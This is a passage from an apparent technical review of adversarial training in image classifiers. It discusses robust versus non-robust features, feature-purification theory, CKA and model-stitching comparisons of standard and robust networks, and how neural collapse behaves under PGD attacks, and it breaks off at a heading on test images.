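Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, reached a more optimistic result for two-class problems in which the classifier may draw any boundary. They proved that the best robust boundary stays close to the best boundary for clean data. The gap is at most of order ε where the clean boundary is smooth, and of order √ε where it may have corners. This is compatible with the result for the toy problem, because nearly every example there lies within 0.06 of the clean boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, so a shift of that size can change most of the labels. The theorem also assumes that the data have continuous densities, whereas the reliable feature in the toy problem takes just two values. It concerns boundaries in the space of images and does not cover hidden layers.

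### Robust and non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this distinction into a general account of adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function *f* from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels *y* = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

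$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is a real pattern in the data that helps on new images but that an attacker can reverse. In the models that *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyses, these features account for the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

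Their best-known experiment tests whether real photographs contain such features. They took CIFAR-10 training images, attacked each one until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary pictures with random labels. A new network trained on them nevertheless scored 63.3% on the original test images, against 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so the features that people see were consistently paired with the wrong answer. A network trained on these images still scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

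Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what training on attacked data does in a simple case, two classes with normally distributed features. The class means come out the same, but the estimated covariance Σ changes to

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where λ falls as the training budget grows. Consider two independent features with the same distance between class means but variances of 0.01 and 1. A standard classifier weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the tight feature counts 100 times as much. With λ = 10 the formula gives variances of 0.14 and 1.19, and the tight feature counts only about nine times as much. In this model adversarial training turns down sensitive features gradually and does not delete them.

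Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They made one dataset meant to contain only the features of a robust network and another meant to contain only those of a standard network. On each dataset, they trained a supervised classifier and three kinds of network that learn without labels, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They then fitted a linear readout to each network and divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on natural images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 in supervised learning but only 0.074 when the network learned by matching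 altered copies. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

The same experiments weaken the other half of the account, that robustness lies in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had found support for this when ordinary training on their "robust" dataset gave a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues tested one such classifier using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and measured robust accuracy of only about 12%. A network trained to match altered copies of images from a robust dataset scored 0.23%. Adversarially trained networks do much better at twice that budget. Filtering the images evidently can't replace adversarial training, so a theory based only on the data is incomplete.

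Not all adversarial examples exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't.

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed that ordinary training finds mostly good features but contaminates each one slightly, and that adversarial training cleans them. Standard and robust networks should then differ much less inside than if adversarial training swapped one set of features for another.

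They proved this for a particular kind of data. Each input is *x* = **M***z* + noise, where the columns of **M** are *d* building blocks at right angles to one another, and *z* lists how much of each block is present. Only about *k* of the *d* entries in *z* are not zero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of those entries, with weights $w^{\star}_j$ of similar size. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero unless their input passes a threshold) learns to predict it. After ordinary training, many hidden units have weights of roughly this form, up to small factors:

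$$w_i \approx \underbrace{\Theta(1)\,\mathbf{M}_j}_{\text{one building block}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) w^{\star}_{j'}\mathbf{M}_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

Here Θ omits constant factors. The dense mixture contains a small amount of every other block. It builds up because each gradient descent step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the blocks, weighted by their influence on the label, is one such direction.

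The mixture has almost no effect on clean inputs because each contains only *k* of the *d* blocks, but an attacker can add a little of all *d* at once. For example, if *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 28, which is close to the proportions in the paper's main theorem, then ignoring constants, a clean input of length 1 typically changes the mixture's response by about 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture changes it by about 0.28, roughly a hundred times as much, and this ratio grows as √*d*. Since the mixture matters so little on clean data, training on that data doesn't remove it. The fault therefore remains even with unlimited examples, which rules out overfitting as the cause.

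Allen-Zhu and Li then proved that adversarial training with a one-step attack makes this network robust to every ℓ2 perturbation up to a certain size. The total squared change in the hidden weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length. They saw something similar in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42% while most units' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

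To prove the theorem, Allen-Zhu and Li fix the output weights, raise the units' thresholds on a set schedule, and begin adversarial training from a network that has already learned the clean data. In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights. The theory still predicts that removing the dense mixtures would sharply reduce displacement under attack. Because the mixtures hardly respond to clean images, removing them should leave the arrangement of clean images in latent space almost unchanged, and CKA might barely detect the difference.

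### Which features a network learns first

Later proofs track how features compete during training. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, assume that an image consists of patches, of which a few contain a strong feature of the class, like a cat's ears, and many contain a weak feature that looks like noise. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network under ordinary training learns mainly the weak feature, and that its robust accuracy falls towards zero. With one-step adversarial training, the same network learns the strong feature and becomes robust.

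Their simulation shows how this happens. Each example has one strong patch of size 2 and 15 weak patches of size 1. With their activation function, a feature's early growth depends on the sum of the cubes of its patch sizes, which is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one. The weak feature therefore grows faster and dominates under ordinary training. Adversarial training begins the same way, with good clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. But the attack budget is 1.2, which is enough to erase a weak patch but not a strong one. Once the network relies heavily on the weak feature, the attack cancels any further gain from it, while the strong feature keeps growing. The switch to the strong feature came after about 150 of 1,000 training steps.

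Li and Li report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For these tests they had to define robust and non-robust features using images reconstructed from robust and standard networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. This is somewhat circular, because each type of network does well on images built from the features of another network of the same type.

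Hidden structure can also become more robust without attacks in training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied *d*-dimensional data that form *k* clusters at right angles to one another, each belonging to one of two classes. They proved that when a two-layer network is trained on the class labels, its hidden units average together the clusters of a class. An attacker can then fool the network by pushing slightly against all the clusters at once, with a perturbation of order √(*d*/*k*). A network with separate units for the clusters would withstand perturbations of order √*d*, which is roughly ten times larger with 100 clusters. Training the same kind of network to identify individual clusters produces these separate units and the greater robustness.

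Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on what networks fail to learn under adversarial training. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) considers classes with two characteristic features and images that show only one of them. Assuming that the network cannot reduce its error by memorising noise, the paper finds that adversarial training is more likely than clean training to miss some of the features in such images.

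Lee and Chung (2026) drop that assumption in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They study adversarial distillation, in which a small network trains on attacked images to reproduce the graded outputs of a robust "teacher" network. In their model, each image contains noise and one of two robust features, and the small network can represent only one of those features. If the teacher is confident on images with the other feature, the small network can match its outputs only by memorising the noise in each image, and that noise eventually overwhelms the robust feature it did learn. This doesn't happen if the teacher is unsure about those images. Their proof makes the network unable to detect the other feature from the start, and the training attacks alter only the patch containing the image's robust feature.

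Experiments suggest that limits of this kind exist. Lee and Chung trained 60 robust ResNet-18 networks and 60 robust WRN-34-10 networks, using six methods with ten random starts each. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images, even at the point of best robust accuracy. The WRN-34-10 networks, which are much larger, had only 1,559 such images in common. Some of what a robust network leaves out may therefore be due to its size rather than the training objective.

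Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, approached the same question with a small network that had to compress 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that they interfere with one another. The adversarially trained version dropped all 70 weak features and no strong ones at every setting, while the standard version dropped none in two of the four settings. The design makes this outcome rather likely, because the strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones and the perturbation budget, 10% of the average input length, is several times the largest value a weak feature can take.

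### How far the models are from deep networks

The proofs about hidden units cover networks with a single hidden layer that reads the input directly, and a "feature" is a direction in the input or in one of its patches. The penultimate layer of ResNet-18 comes after 17 layers of weights that are all trained together. Li and Li name deep networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as open problems. The idealised data may be an even greater limitation, because the theorist decides in advance which features are robust and usually puts them at right angles to each other, whereas nobody has a list of the robust features in photographs.

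The models also differ in what adversarial training changes. In the patch data, it makes a different feature dominant, whereas in the sparse data it leaves nearly all of each feature unchanged. Both models imply that an attack should move the features in use less in a robust network than in a standard one, but they suggest different degrees of similarity between the two networks on clean images. Most of the theorems hold only for sufficiently large *d* and leave the constants unspecified, so they give no figure for the displacement or the safe radius of a real CIFAR-10 network.

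## Similarity scores between standard and robust networks

Researchers can use similarity scores to test whether adversarial training gives a network different features or only cleans up the ones it has. Several groups have computed these scores for real networks, and some have also examined whether robust networks resemble one another.

### Scores on clean images

Cianfarani and colleagues made the most detailed layer-by-layer comparison. They trained standard and robust versions of WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10, and of ResNet-50 on two small subsets of ImageNet called ImageNette and ImageWoof. For the robust versions, they used 10-step PGD images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two datasets. They computed linear CKA between every pair of layers, counting each convolution, normalisation step and activation as a layer, so WRN-28-10 has about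 80 layers.

The standard networks show clear block structure (long runs of similar layers). In the robust networks, the blocks almost disappear and distant layers have high CKA. This pattern appeared on all three datasets. The rise in long-range similarity is not specific to CKA, since it also appeared in ResNet-18 when measured with Procrustes and with SVCCA, which aligns the main directions of two layers before correlating them. A network trained with TRADES also closely resembled one trained with PGD.

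Cianfarani and colleagues trained the network at one, four and eight times its basic width, with training budgets of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The blocks grew fainter as the budget rose and eventually vanished. Extra width made them slightly clearer at small budgets but had little effect at large ones.

They also compared robust networks directly with standard ones and found low CKA. A low score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two standard networks that start from different random weights also differ somewhat. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) provides a baseline for the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Two standard networks with different random starts had a CKA of 0.967, and two robust networks (ℓ2 training budget 1.0) had 0.937. A robust and a standard network had 0.536,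 so the random start explains very little of the difference.

The strength of the training attack also seems to matter. Nanda and colleagues found that CKA with a standard network was 0.64 when they trained with one attack step and 0.56 when they trained with ten. The ten-step network was also more robust, with 51.5% accuracy under attack compared with 34.6% for the one-step network.

These figures fit a change of features better than a light cleaning of them, but they aren't conclusive. Nanda and colleagues measured CKA on training images, and part of the gap could reflect how tightly each kind of network clusters images of the same class, even if both use much the same features to recognise it. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem also assumes that adversarial training starts from an already trained network, whereas these networks started from random weights.

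### Scores under attack

Cianfarani and colleagues next attacked each network with 20-step PGD and used CKA to compare every layer's representations of the clean and attacked images. In standard networks, the similarity starts close to 1 and falls to nearly 0 by the last layers. In robust networks, the similarity stays high through most of the network and drops only in the last ten or so layers.

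We would expect a score of roughly zero from an attack that succeeds on every image. By the last layers, images of the same class lie close together, and an attack that changes every label moves them into other classes' clusters, destroying the pattern of similarities between images that CKA compares. The high scores in robust networks are harder to interpret, because these networks still misclassify more than half of the attacked test images, and CKA can miss shifts large enough to change a label.

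Representations in up to a third of the early layers hardly changed under attack, even in standard networks, and Cianfarani and colleagues concluded that these layers are robust without any special training. But the clean and attacked images are already nearly identical as pixels, so the high similarity scores in early layers mean only that the network has not yet amplified the perturbation. These layers may still contribute to the failure that follows.

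Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, tested whether the pattern depends on learning from labels. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of one image and different representations to different images. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using contrastive learning, a version of it that uses labels, and ordinary supervised learning. In all three cases, the representations of clean and attacked images diverged in standard networks but stayed close after adversarial training with 5-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training also made distant layers more similar in all three cases.

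In one of Ghofrani and colleagues' robust networks, unlike the others, CKA between clean and attacked representations dipped in the middle layers. This network had label-free contrastive training on attacked images, followed by a linear classifier trained on its frozen features. Further adversarial training of the whole network, now with labels, reduced the dip and made the network more robust. They conclude that raising this similarity, especially near the output, improves robustness. But the extra training changed the weights, the objective and the use of labels together, so the higher similarity may be a result of the greater robustness rather than its cause.

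Researchers have also used similarity scores to explain why some attacks transfer between networks. Cianfarani and colleagues made images to fool a standard WRN-28-10. These cut the accuracy of a standard network half as wide to 4%, but a robust WRN-28-10 still classified 88% of them correctly. Images made to fool the robust WRN-28-10 transferred poorly to the standard one, which classified 79% correctly. On these images, CKA between the two networks drops immediately after the input, and Cianfarani and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to this difference. The explanation is plausible but rather weak, since the two kinds of network also have low CKA on clean images.

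### Specialisation and capacity

Cianfarani and colleagues interpret the high similarity between distant layers as a loss of specialisation, in which the layers of a robust network partly duplicate one another instead of performing distinct functions as they do in a standard network. They suggest this happens because resisting attacks is a harder task, so a network of a given size has less capacity relative to what it has to learn. As this account predicts, similarity between distant layers increases when the network is narrower or the perturbation budget used in training is larger.

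Their own accuracy figures make the capacity explanation less convincing. At a training budget of 8/255, the narrowest network classified only 50.9% of attacked training images correctly, so it clearly fit the data poorly. The network eight times as wide reached 98.2%. If a shortage of capacity caused the long-range similarity, the similarity should have been substantially weaker in the wider network, but it was not. However, the capacity to fit training images differs from the capacity to learn features that hold up on new ones, and accuracy on attacked test images rose only from 42.9% to 47.2%.

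Block structure is also an unreliable sign of specialisation. Nguyen and colleagues traced it in large standard networks to a small group of images with unusually large activations. Adversarial training might remove the blocks simply by preventing a few images from dominating the scores, and recomputing the scores without those images would test this. Cianfarani and colleagues found that attacked images produce much stronger blocks in standard networks than clean images do, even in narrow networks. The networks misclassify the attacked images, so clear blocks aren't evidence that the layers have specialised well. Cianfarani and colleagues regard the blocks under attack as a separate phenomenon.

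A different way of comparing layers gives the opposite result. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (Kvinge, Jorgenson et al., 2022) makes 19 tiny changes to a single image, such as a slight rotation, blur or shift in brightness. Each change moves the image's representation in some direction at every layer. Frame CKA, the paper's measure, applies CKA to the arrangement of these 19 directions instead of the arrangement of many images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the layers of a robust network (ℓ2 training budget 5) differed from one another more than the layers of a standard network did.

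The two results are compatible because a series of layers can pass on the overall layout of the images almost unchanged while each layer alters how the representation responds to small changes around an image. Ordinary CKA would then be high and frame CKA low. The experiments used different datasets, norms and perturbation budgets, so they are not exactly comparable, but they do undermine the inference that similar layers are redundant. The behaviour around each image may well matter more for a defence against small perturbations.

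Similarity scores from the final network also don't show how the late layers of robust networks change during training. In Cianfarani and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, the first two of the three groups of layers were close to their final state after ten passes through the data. The later layers kept changing, particularly after about 30 passes, when the loss on attacked validation images began to rise. TRADES, another adversarial training method, ended with similar representations but without this instability. Comparisons of late layers may therefore depend on when training stops.

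### Exchanging layers between networks

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested whether one network can use another's representations. They used model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the later layers of another through a single affine layer (a linear map plus constants) and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs well, the first network's representation contains the information the second network's layers need, in a form that an affine layer can convert.

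Every combination of robust and standard ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 worked when stitched at any of eight points, with the joining layer trained for clean accuracy. Low CKA between a robust and a standard network therefore doesn't mean that they encode incompatible information about the classes.

Robust accuracy, which they measured with AutoAttack, was another matter. Here they trained the joining layer on attacked images:

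| First layers | Remaining layers | Robust accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Preserved at every joining point |
| Standard | Robust | Partly recovered in the first few layers, then lost |
| Robust | Standard | Poor in the first half, preserved in the last layers |

A standard network's last layers can thus replace those of a robust network with little loss, but its early and middle layers can't. Judged by clean accuracy, even the last layers of a network trained on house numbers could replace those of a CIFAR-10 network. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to exchange because images are already grouped by class before they reach them.

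Measured by CKA, early layers barely change under attack in either kind of network, but replacing more than the first few robust layers with standard ones removes the robustness. The replacement result qualifies the CKA evidence, and Balogh and Jelasity also criticise using CKA on early layers.

Stitching also has a weakness, because the joining layer can change the behaviour it is supposed to test. Balogh and Jelasity inserted a joining layer into a single robust network, without changing the features on either side, and trained the layer only for clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose at almost every insertion point, but robust accuracy fell sharply when the layer was in the first half of the network.

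### The claim that robust networks converge

Robust networks might resemble each other even if they differ from standard ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggested in *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021) that the features of one slightly robust network could help explain those of every standard network trained on the same kind of data. Jones, Springer and colleagues went further in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), arguing that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture.

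Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, starts from a problem with comparing networks on ordinary photographs. If one network detects cats' ears and another detects cats' tails, they will respond to many of the same images, because most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail. The two networks therefore get a high CKA score even though they use different features.

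Image inversion separates such features. The method starts with a target image, such as a cat, and an image from another class, such as a toucan. Gradient descent changes the toucan's pixels until its penultimate-layer representation in one network is close to the cat's. If that network relies on tails, the altered toucan should have a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. A second network that relies on ears will then represent the altered toucan and the original cat differently. Repeating this for many pairs produces images that contain mainly the features the first network uses, and researchers can then compute CKA between the two networks on those images.

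Jones and colleagues applied this to nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between standard networks was 0.67 on ordinary validation images but much lower on inverted images, so the ordinary images had made the networks look more alike than they were. As a network became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture rose. This led them to propose the modified universality hypothesis, which holds that requiring robustness leads different architectures to learn similar features.

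Nanda and colleagues proposed nearly the same test at the same time, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they made a second image with almost the same representation in a reference network. They then gave both sets to another network and computed CKA between its two sets of representations. A high score means that changes which don't affect the reference network don't affect the other one much either, so they call it a measure of shared invariance. Each pair of networks has two scores, because either one can be the reference:

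| Pair of ResNet-18 networks | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance | Same label on the constructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Two robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
| Robust and standard, robust as reference | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% |
| Robust and standard, standard as reference | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% |

On ordinary images, the two standard networks are slightly more alike than the two robust ones, but on the constructed images the robust networks are much more alike.

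The last two rows also fit Jones and colleagues' finding that the overlap between robust and standard networks is asymmetric. Images built to match a robust network's representation are meaningful inputs to a standard network, but the reverse is less true. One would expect this if standard networks use many of the same features as robust ones, plus others that robust networks don't use, as Ilyas and colleagues' account implies.

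The method has some limits. Inversion is very close to an adversarial attack with no cap on how much the image can change, and Jones's published code runs it through a library's attack function with the cap set too high to matter. For a standard network, the altered toucan usually still looks like a toucan, and other networks respond to it as one. Low similarity between standard networks on these images therefore partly reflects how easily they are fooled. The high scores are also averages over typical constructed images. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that matched in one network and differed as much as possible in the other, the score fell below 0.1 even for two robust networks.

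Different kinds of adversarial training can also produce different representations. Nanda and colleagues compared PGD training with TRADES and with MART, another variant, at similar levels of clean and robust accuracy. Scores for shared invariance were mostly around 0.5, although PGD and TRADES were more similar to each other. Cianfarani and colleagues varied the kind of attack. Networks trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks were very similar. More surprisingly, so were a network trained against artificial snow and one trained against Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes. The Gabor-trained network had 93.1% clean accuracy and 92.5% under its own attack, which suggests that this attack was easy to resist. The snow and Gabor networks may be similar simply because both stayed closer to standard networks.

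Two other results seem to support convergence, but less directly. Ghofrani and colleagues found that networks trained by different learning methods became more alike after adversarial training. They describe the low scores before it as a difference between attacked representations, so some of the increase may come from attacks damaging the representations less. Kvinge and colleagues found higher frame CKA between ResNet-50 networks with training budgets of 3 and 5 than between networks with budgets of 0.1 and 5. But 3 is much closer to 5 than 0.1 is, and networks trained in similar ways might resemble each other even without general convergence.

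### A retest with more measures and datasets

Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis more broadly, using seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet1k, four on its 100-class subset ImageNet100, and seven on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 training budgets ranged from 0 to 3 on the ImageNet sets and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared penultimate-layer representations only between networks trained on the same dataset with the same budget. Besides CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard overlap, they used representation topology divergence, which compares how points connect into clusters and loops at different scales.

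On ImageNet1k, similarity rose with the training budget on all four measures, as Jones and colleagues had found, so the trend is not specific to CKA. The trend did not hold for ordinary images from the other datasets, where only Jaccard overlap correlated significantly with robustness. The networks were already very similar on ImageNet100, which left less room for an increase, but similarity was much lower on CIFAR-10.

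The CIFAR-10 result deserves less weight than the others because Klabunde and colleagues reused their ImageNet training settings almost unchanged, and the networks varied greatly in quality. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 81.5% to 94.2% for the standard networks and from 57.5% to 86.1% for those trained with a budget of 1. Networks that differ this much in what they have learned will probably have different representations. Nanda and colleagues' two robust ResNet-18 networks, also trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1, had a CKA of 0.937, but they shared an architecture and the score was computed on training images.

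With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets, and on ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10 the networks also gave these images the same label more often. Robust networks therefore seem to rely on more similar features than standard ones, even where similarity on ordinary photographs doesn't rise.

On ordinary images, by contrast, two networks gave the same label less often on average as the training budget rose. Some of this drop comes from lower accuracy, because two networks that are both wrong can choose different labels. The accuracy gap between architectures also grew, which lowered the maximum possible agreement. With standard training, ResNet-18 and the widest ResNet had accuracies of 69.8% and 77.9% on ImageNet1k, so they could agree on at most about 92% of images. At a training budget of 3, their accuracies were 53.1% and 69.7%, and the maximum was about 83%.

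Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement was well below the maximum that the networks' accuracy allowed, so accuracy alone did not force it down. They also report that agreement rose relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, although they consider the lowest value unrealistic. The fall in agreement is good evidence against the strong claim that one robust network can replace another, but weaker evidence that adversarial training makes networks diverge.

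### How similar representations can give different predictions

Using the ImageNet1k networks trained at a budget of 3, Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the high average similarity hides differences in representation on images that two networks label differently. By three of the four measures, representations were more similar for those images. Jaccard overlap was lower, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

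The remaining candidate is the linear readout, which none of these measures takes into account. Suppose two networks have identical representations, so every similarity measure gives them a perfect score, and both represent a particular image as (1.0, 0.9). The first network uses the first number as its score for "husky" and the second as its score for "malamute", so it picks husky by 0.1. The second network has the same readout except that it multiplies the second number by 1.2. This raises its score for malamute to 1.08, so it picks malamute.

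Small differences between the representations can have the same effect. If the second network had the first one's readout but gave the image the representation (1.0, 1.02), it would also pick malamute. CKA gives most weight to larger differences, such as those between dogs and vehicles, so this one would barely change the score.

To test the role of the readout, Klabunde and colleagues removed it from each robust network, froze the other layers and trained a new readout on the ImageNet training set for 30 passes. The new readouts agreed with one another more often than the original readouts of either the robust or the standard networks, except in pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new readout performed poorly. Agreement increased even though clean accuracy generally fell slightly, which would normally reduce agreement.

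They suggest that the original readouts had too little time to settle. Earlier work indicates that a network's layers converge roughly in order from the input upwards, so the readout would receive stable features only near the end of training. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The new readouts all learned from fixed features with the same training recipe, while each original had learned alongside the rest of its network from images altered to fool that particular network. The new readouts also lost some robustness, so part of the original disagreement may have come from differences in how the networks had adjusted their decision boundaries to withstand attack.

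## How classes are arranged in the last hidden layer

The similarity scores don't use the images' labels. With labels, researchers can measure where each class sits in the last hidden layer, how tightly its images cluster there, and how an attack changes the clusters. The published results seem to conflict. One set of experiments found that robust networks arrange their classes in the same tidy pattern as standard ones, while other researchers report that robust networks spread their classes out, break them up or tangle them together.

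### Neural collapse

The classes settle into a regular arrangement when training continues long after a network has learned to classify every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this arrangement in three kinds of network on seven datasets and named it neural collapse. The representations of each class converge towards their mean. The class means become equally distant from the average of all the representations, and the angle between any two of them, measured from that average, becomes the same. Each class's weight vector in the readout comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, and the network ends up assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean.

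The size of the angle follows from a little algebra. Let $u_1,\dots,u_C$ be the directions of the *C* class means, each scaled to length 1. They add up to zero, because the means are equally long and measured from their own average. If every pair is separated by the same angle θ, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_c u_c\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, ten are 96.4 degrees apart and a hundred are 90.6. No arrangement can keep the closest pair further apart. The squared length of the sum of the classes' unit vectors can't be negative, so the average cosine between *C* classes can't fall below −1/(*C*−1). The classes form a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, it spans only nine of the 512 dimensions in ResNet-18's penultimate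 layer.

Collapse is a matter of degree. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), it begins before a network reaches perfect training accuracy and goes on gradually afterwards. Researchers usually track its first part, the shrinking of each class, with

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the images around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which does the work of division here. The score is zero when every image sits exactly on its class mean. For ten classes it adds up nine ratios of within-class to between-class variance, one for each direction in which the class means differ. Spread in the other 503 dimensions of ResNet-18 does not enter the sum, so a low score leaves open how much images of the same class differ there.

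### Cluster leaping in standard networks

Su and colleagues tested whether the simplex persists when images are attacked. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG11, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data, with three runs of each. They then attacked the training images using 10-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They reached the same conclusions with ℓ2 attacks and on ImageNette.

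In standard networks, the features of clean training images collapsed as expected. The collapse measures barely changed when Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value. On CIFAR-10, this noise has about the same ℓ2 norm as the largest perturbation PGD could use.

PGD reduced accuracy to zero, and when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, they no longer found tight clusters or equal angles. Much of the structure returned when they grouped the same images by the class the network now predicted. For example, the mean of the images wrongly labelled "truck" pointed almost the same way as the mean of the clean trucks. The angle between the two was roughly 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, compared with 96 degrees between classes. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping.

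An attack could have changed the labels without producing this pattern. An untargeted attack only raises the loss on the correct label, without specifying where the representation should go. The boundary between two class means of equal length lies halfway between them, so the attacked images could have ended up far from every class or stopped just past the boundary. They probably went further because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label flips, and the loss rises as the wrong class's lead over the correct class grows.

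The equal-angle result assumes classes of equal size, but untargeted attacks send many more images to some classes than to others. Su and colleagues therefore also ran targeted attacks in a ring, pushing class 1 towards class 2, class 2 towards class 3, and so on. Every attack succeeded. The means of the attacked groups were again at equal angles and closely aligned with the clean means of their target classes. However, these means had uneven lengths, and the attacked images were more scattered around them than clean images were around theirs.

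A move from one class to another is about as long as the median distance between clean images, so the normalised displacement would be close to 1.

Su and colleagues' standard networks were close to the ideal collapsed arrangement and had no robustness, although Papyan and colleagues had suggested that collapse makes networks more robust. Collapse pulls clean images away from the boundaries but does not limit *L*, the sensitivity of the layers below to changes in the image.

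### PGD training and the TRADES counterexample

Su and colleagues next trained networks with PGD until the networks classified every training image correctly, clean or attacked. The class means of the clean images then formed a simplex, as did those of the attacked images. The angle between clean and attacked means fell almost to zero, so the two simplexes were nearly the same. Attacked images were more spread out around their class means than clean ones.

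The angle between the two sets of means grew early in training before it shrank. Su and colleagues suggest that the network at first has no clear clusters for an attack to move images out of. Clusters of clean images then form, attacks start to move images out of them, and the network learns only later to keep attacked images in them. As the perturbation budget used in training rose towards 8/255, images attacked at 8/255 formed a better simplex.

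The collapse of the attacked images is unsurprising, because PGD training uses them as the training data, and training data usually collapse if training goes on long enough. The behaviour of the clean images is more informative. The network never updates its weights on them directly, yet they cluster around the same class means, and more tightly than the attacked images do.

Su and colleagues trained networks with TRADES that were robust even though their class means did not approach this shared simplex. Training ran for the same 400 passes, and both parts of the loss fell towards zero, but the spread within classes remained roughly ten times as large as after PGD training, for both clean and attacked images. Su and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the TRADES penalty depends only on how closely the outputs for clean and attacked images agree, and two moderately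 confident outputs can agree as well as two very confident ones.

Collapse therefore doesn't guarantee that a standard network is robust, and a TRADES network can be robust without it. A simplex is poor evidence about a network's robustness unless it also includes the attacked images.

### Class centres in earlier layers

Su and colleagues also built a simple classifier at each layer that gives an image the label of the nearest class mean. In the early layers of standard networks, this classifier correctly labelled about 40% of attacked images in both the training and test sets, although the attack had fooled the full network on essentially all of them. The early-layer representations of attacked images were also as collapsed as those of clean images. This agrees with the high layer-wise CKA between clean and attacked images early in a network.

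The 40% figure probably overstates the robustness of those layers, because PGD optimised each perturbation against the network's final output, not against the early-layer classifier. An attack that used that classifier's gradient would probably reduce its accuracy much further. Its accuracy under attack was also higher than that of the corresponding classifiers in robust networks, but the perturbations were made separately for each network, and Su and colleagues warn that the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

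In both kinds of network, collapse on clean images increases steadily from the input to the output. The increase is slower in robust networks.

### Test images

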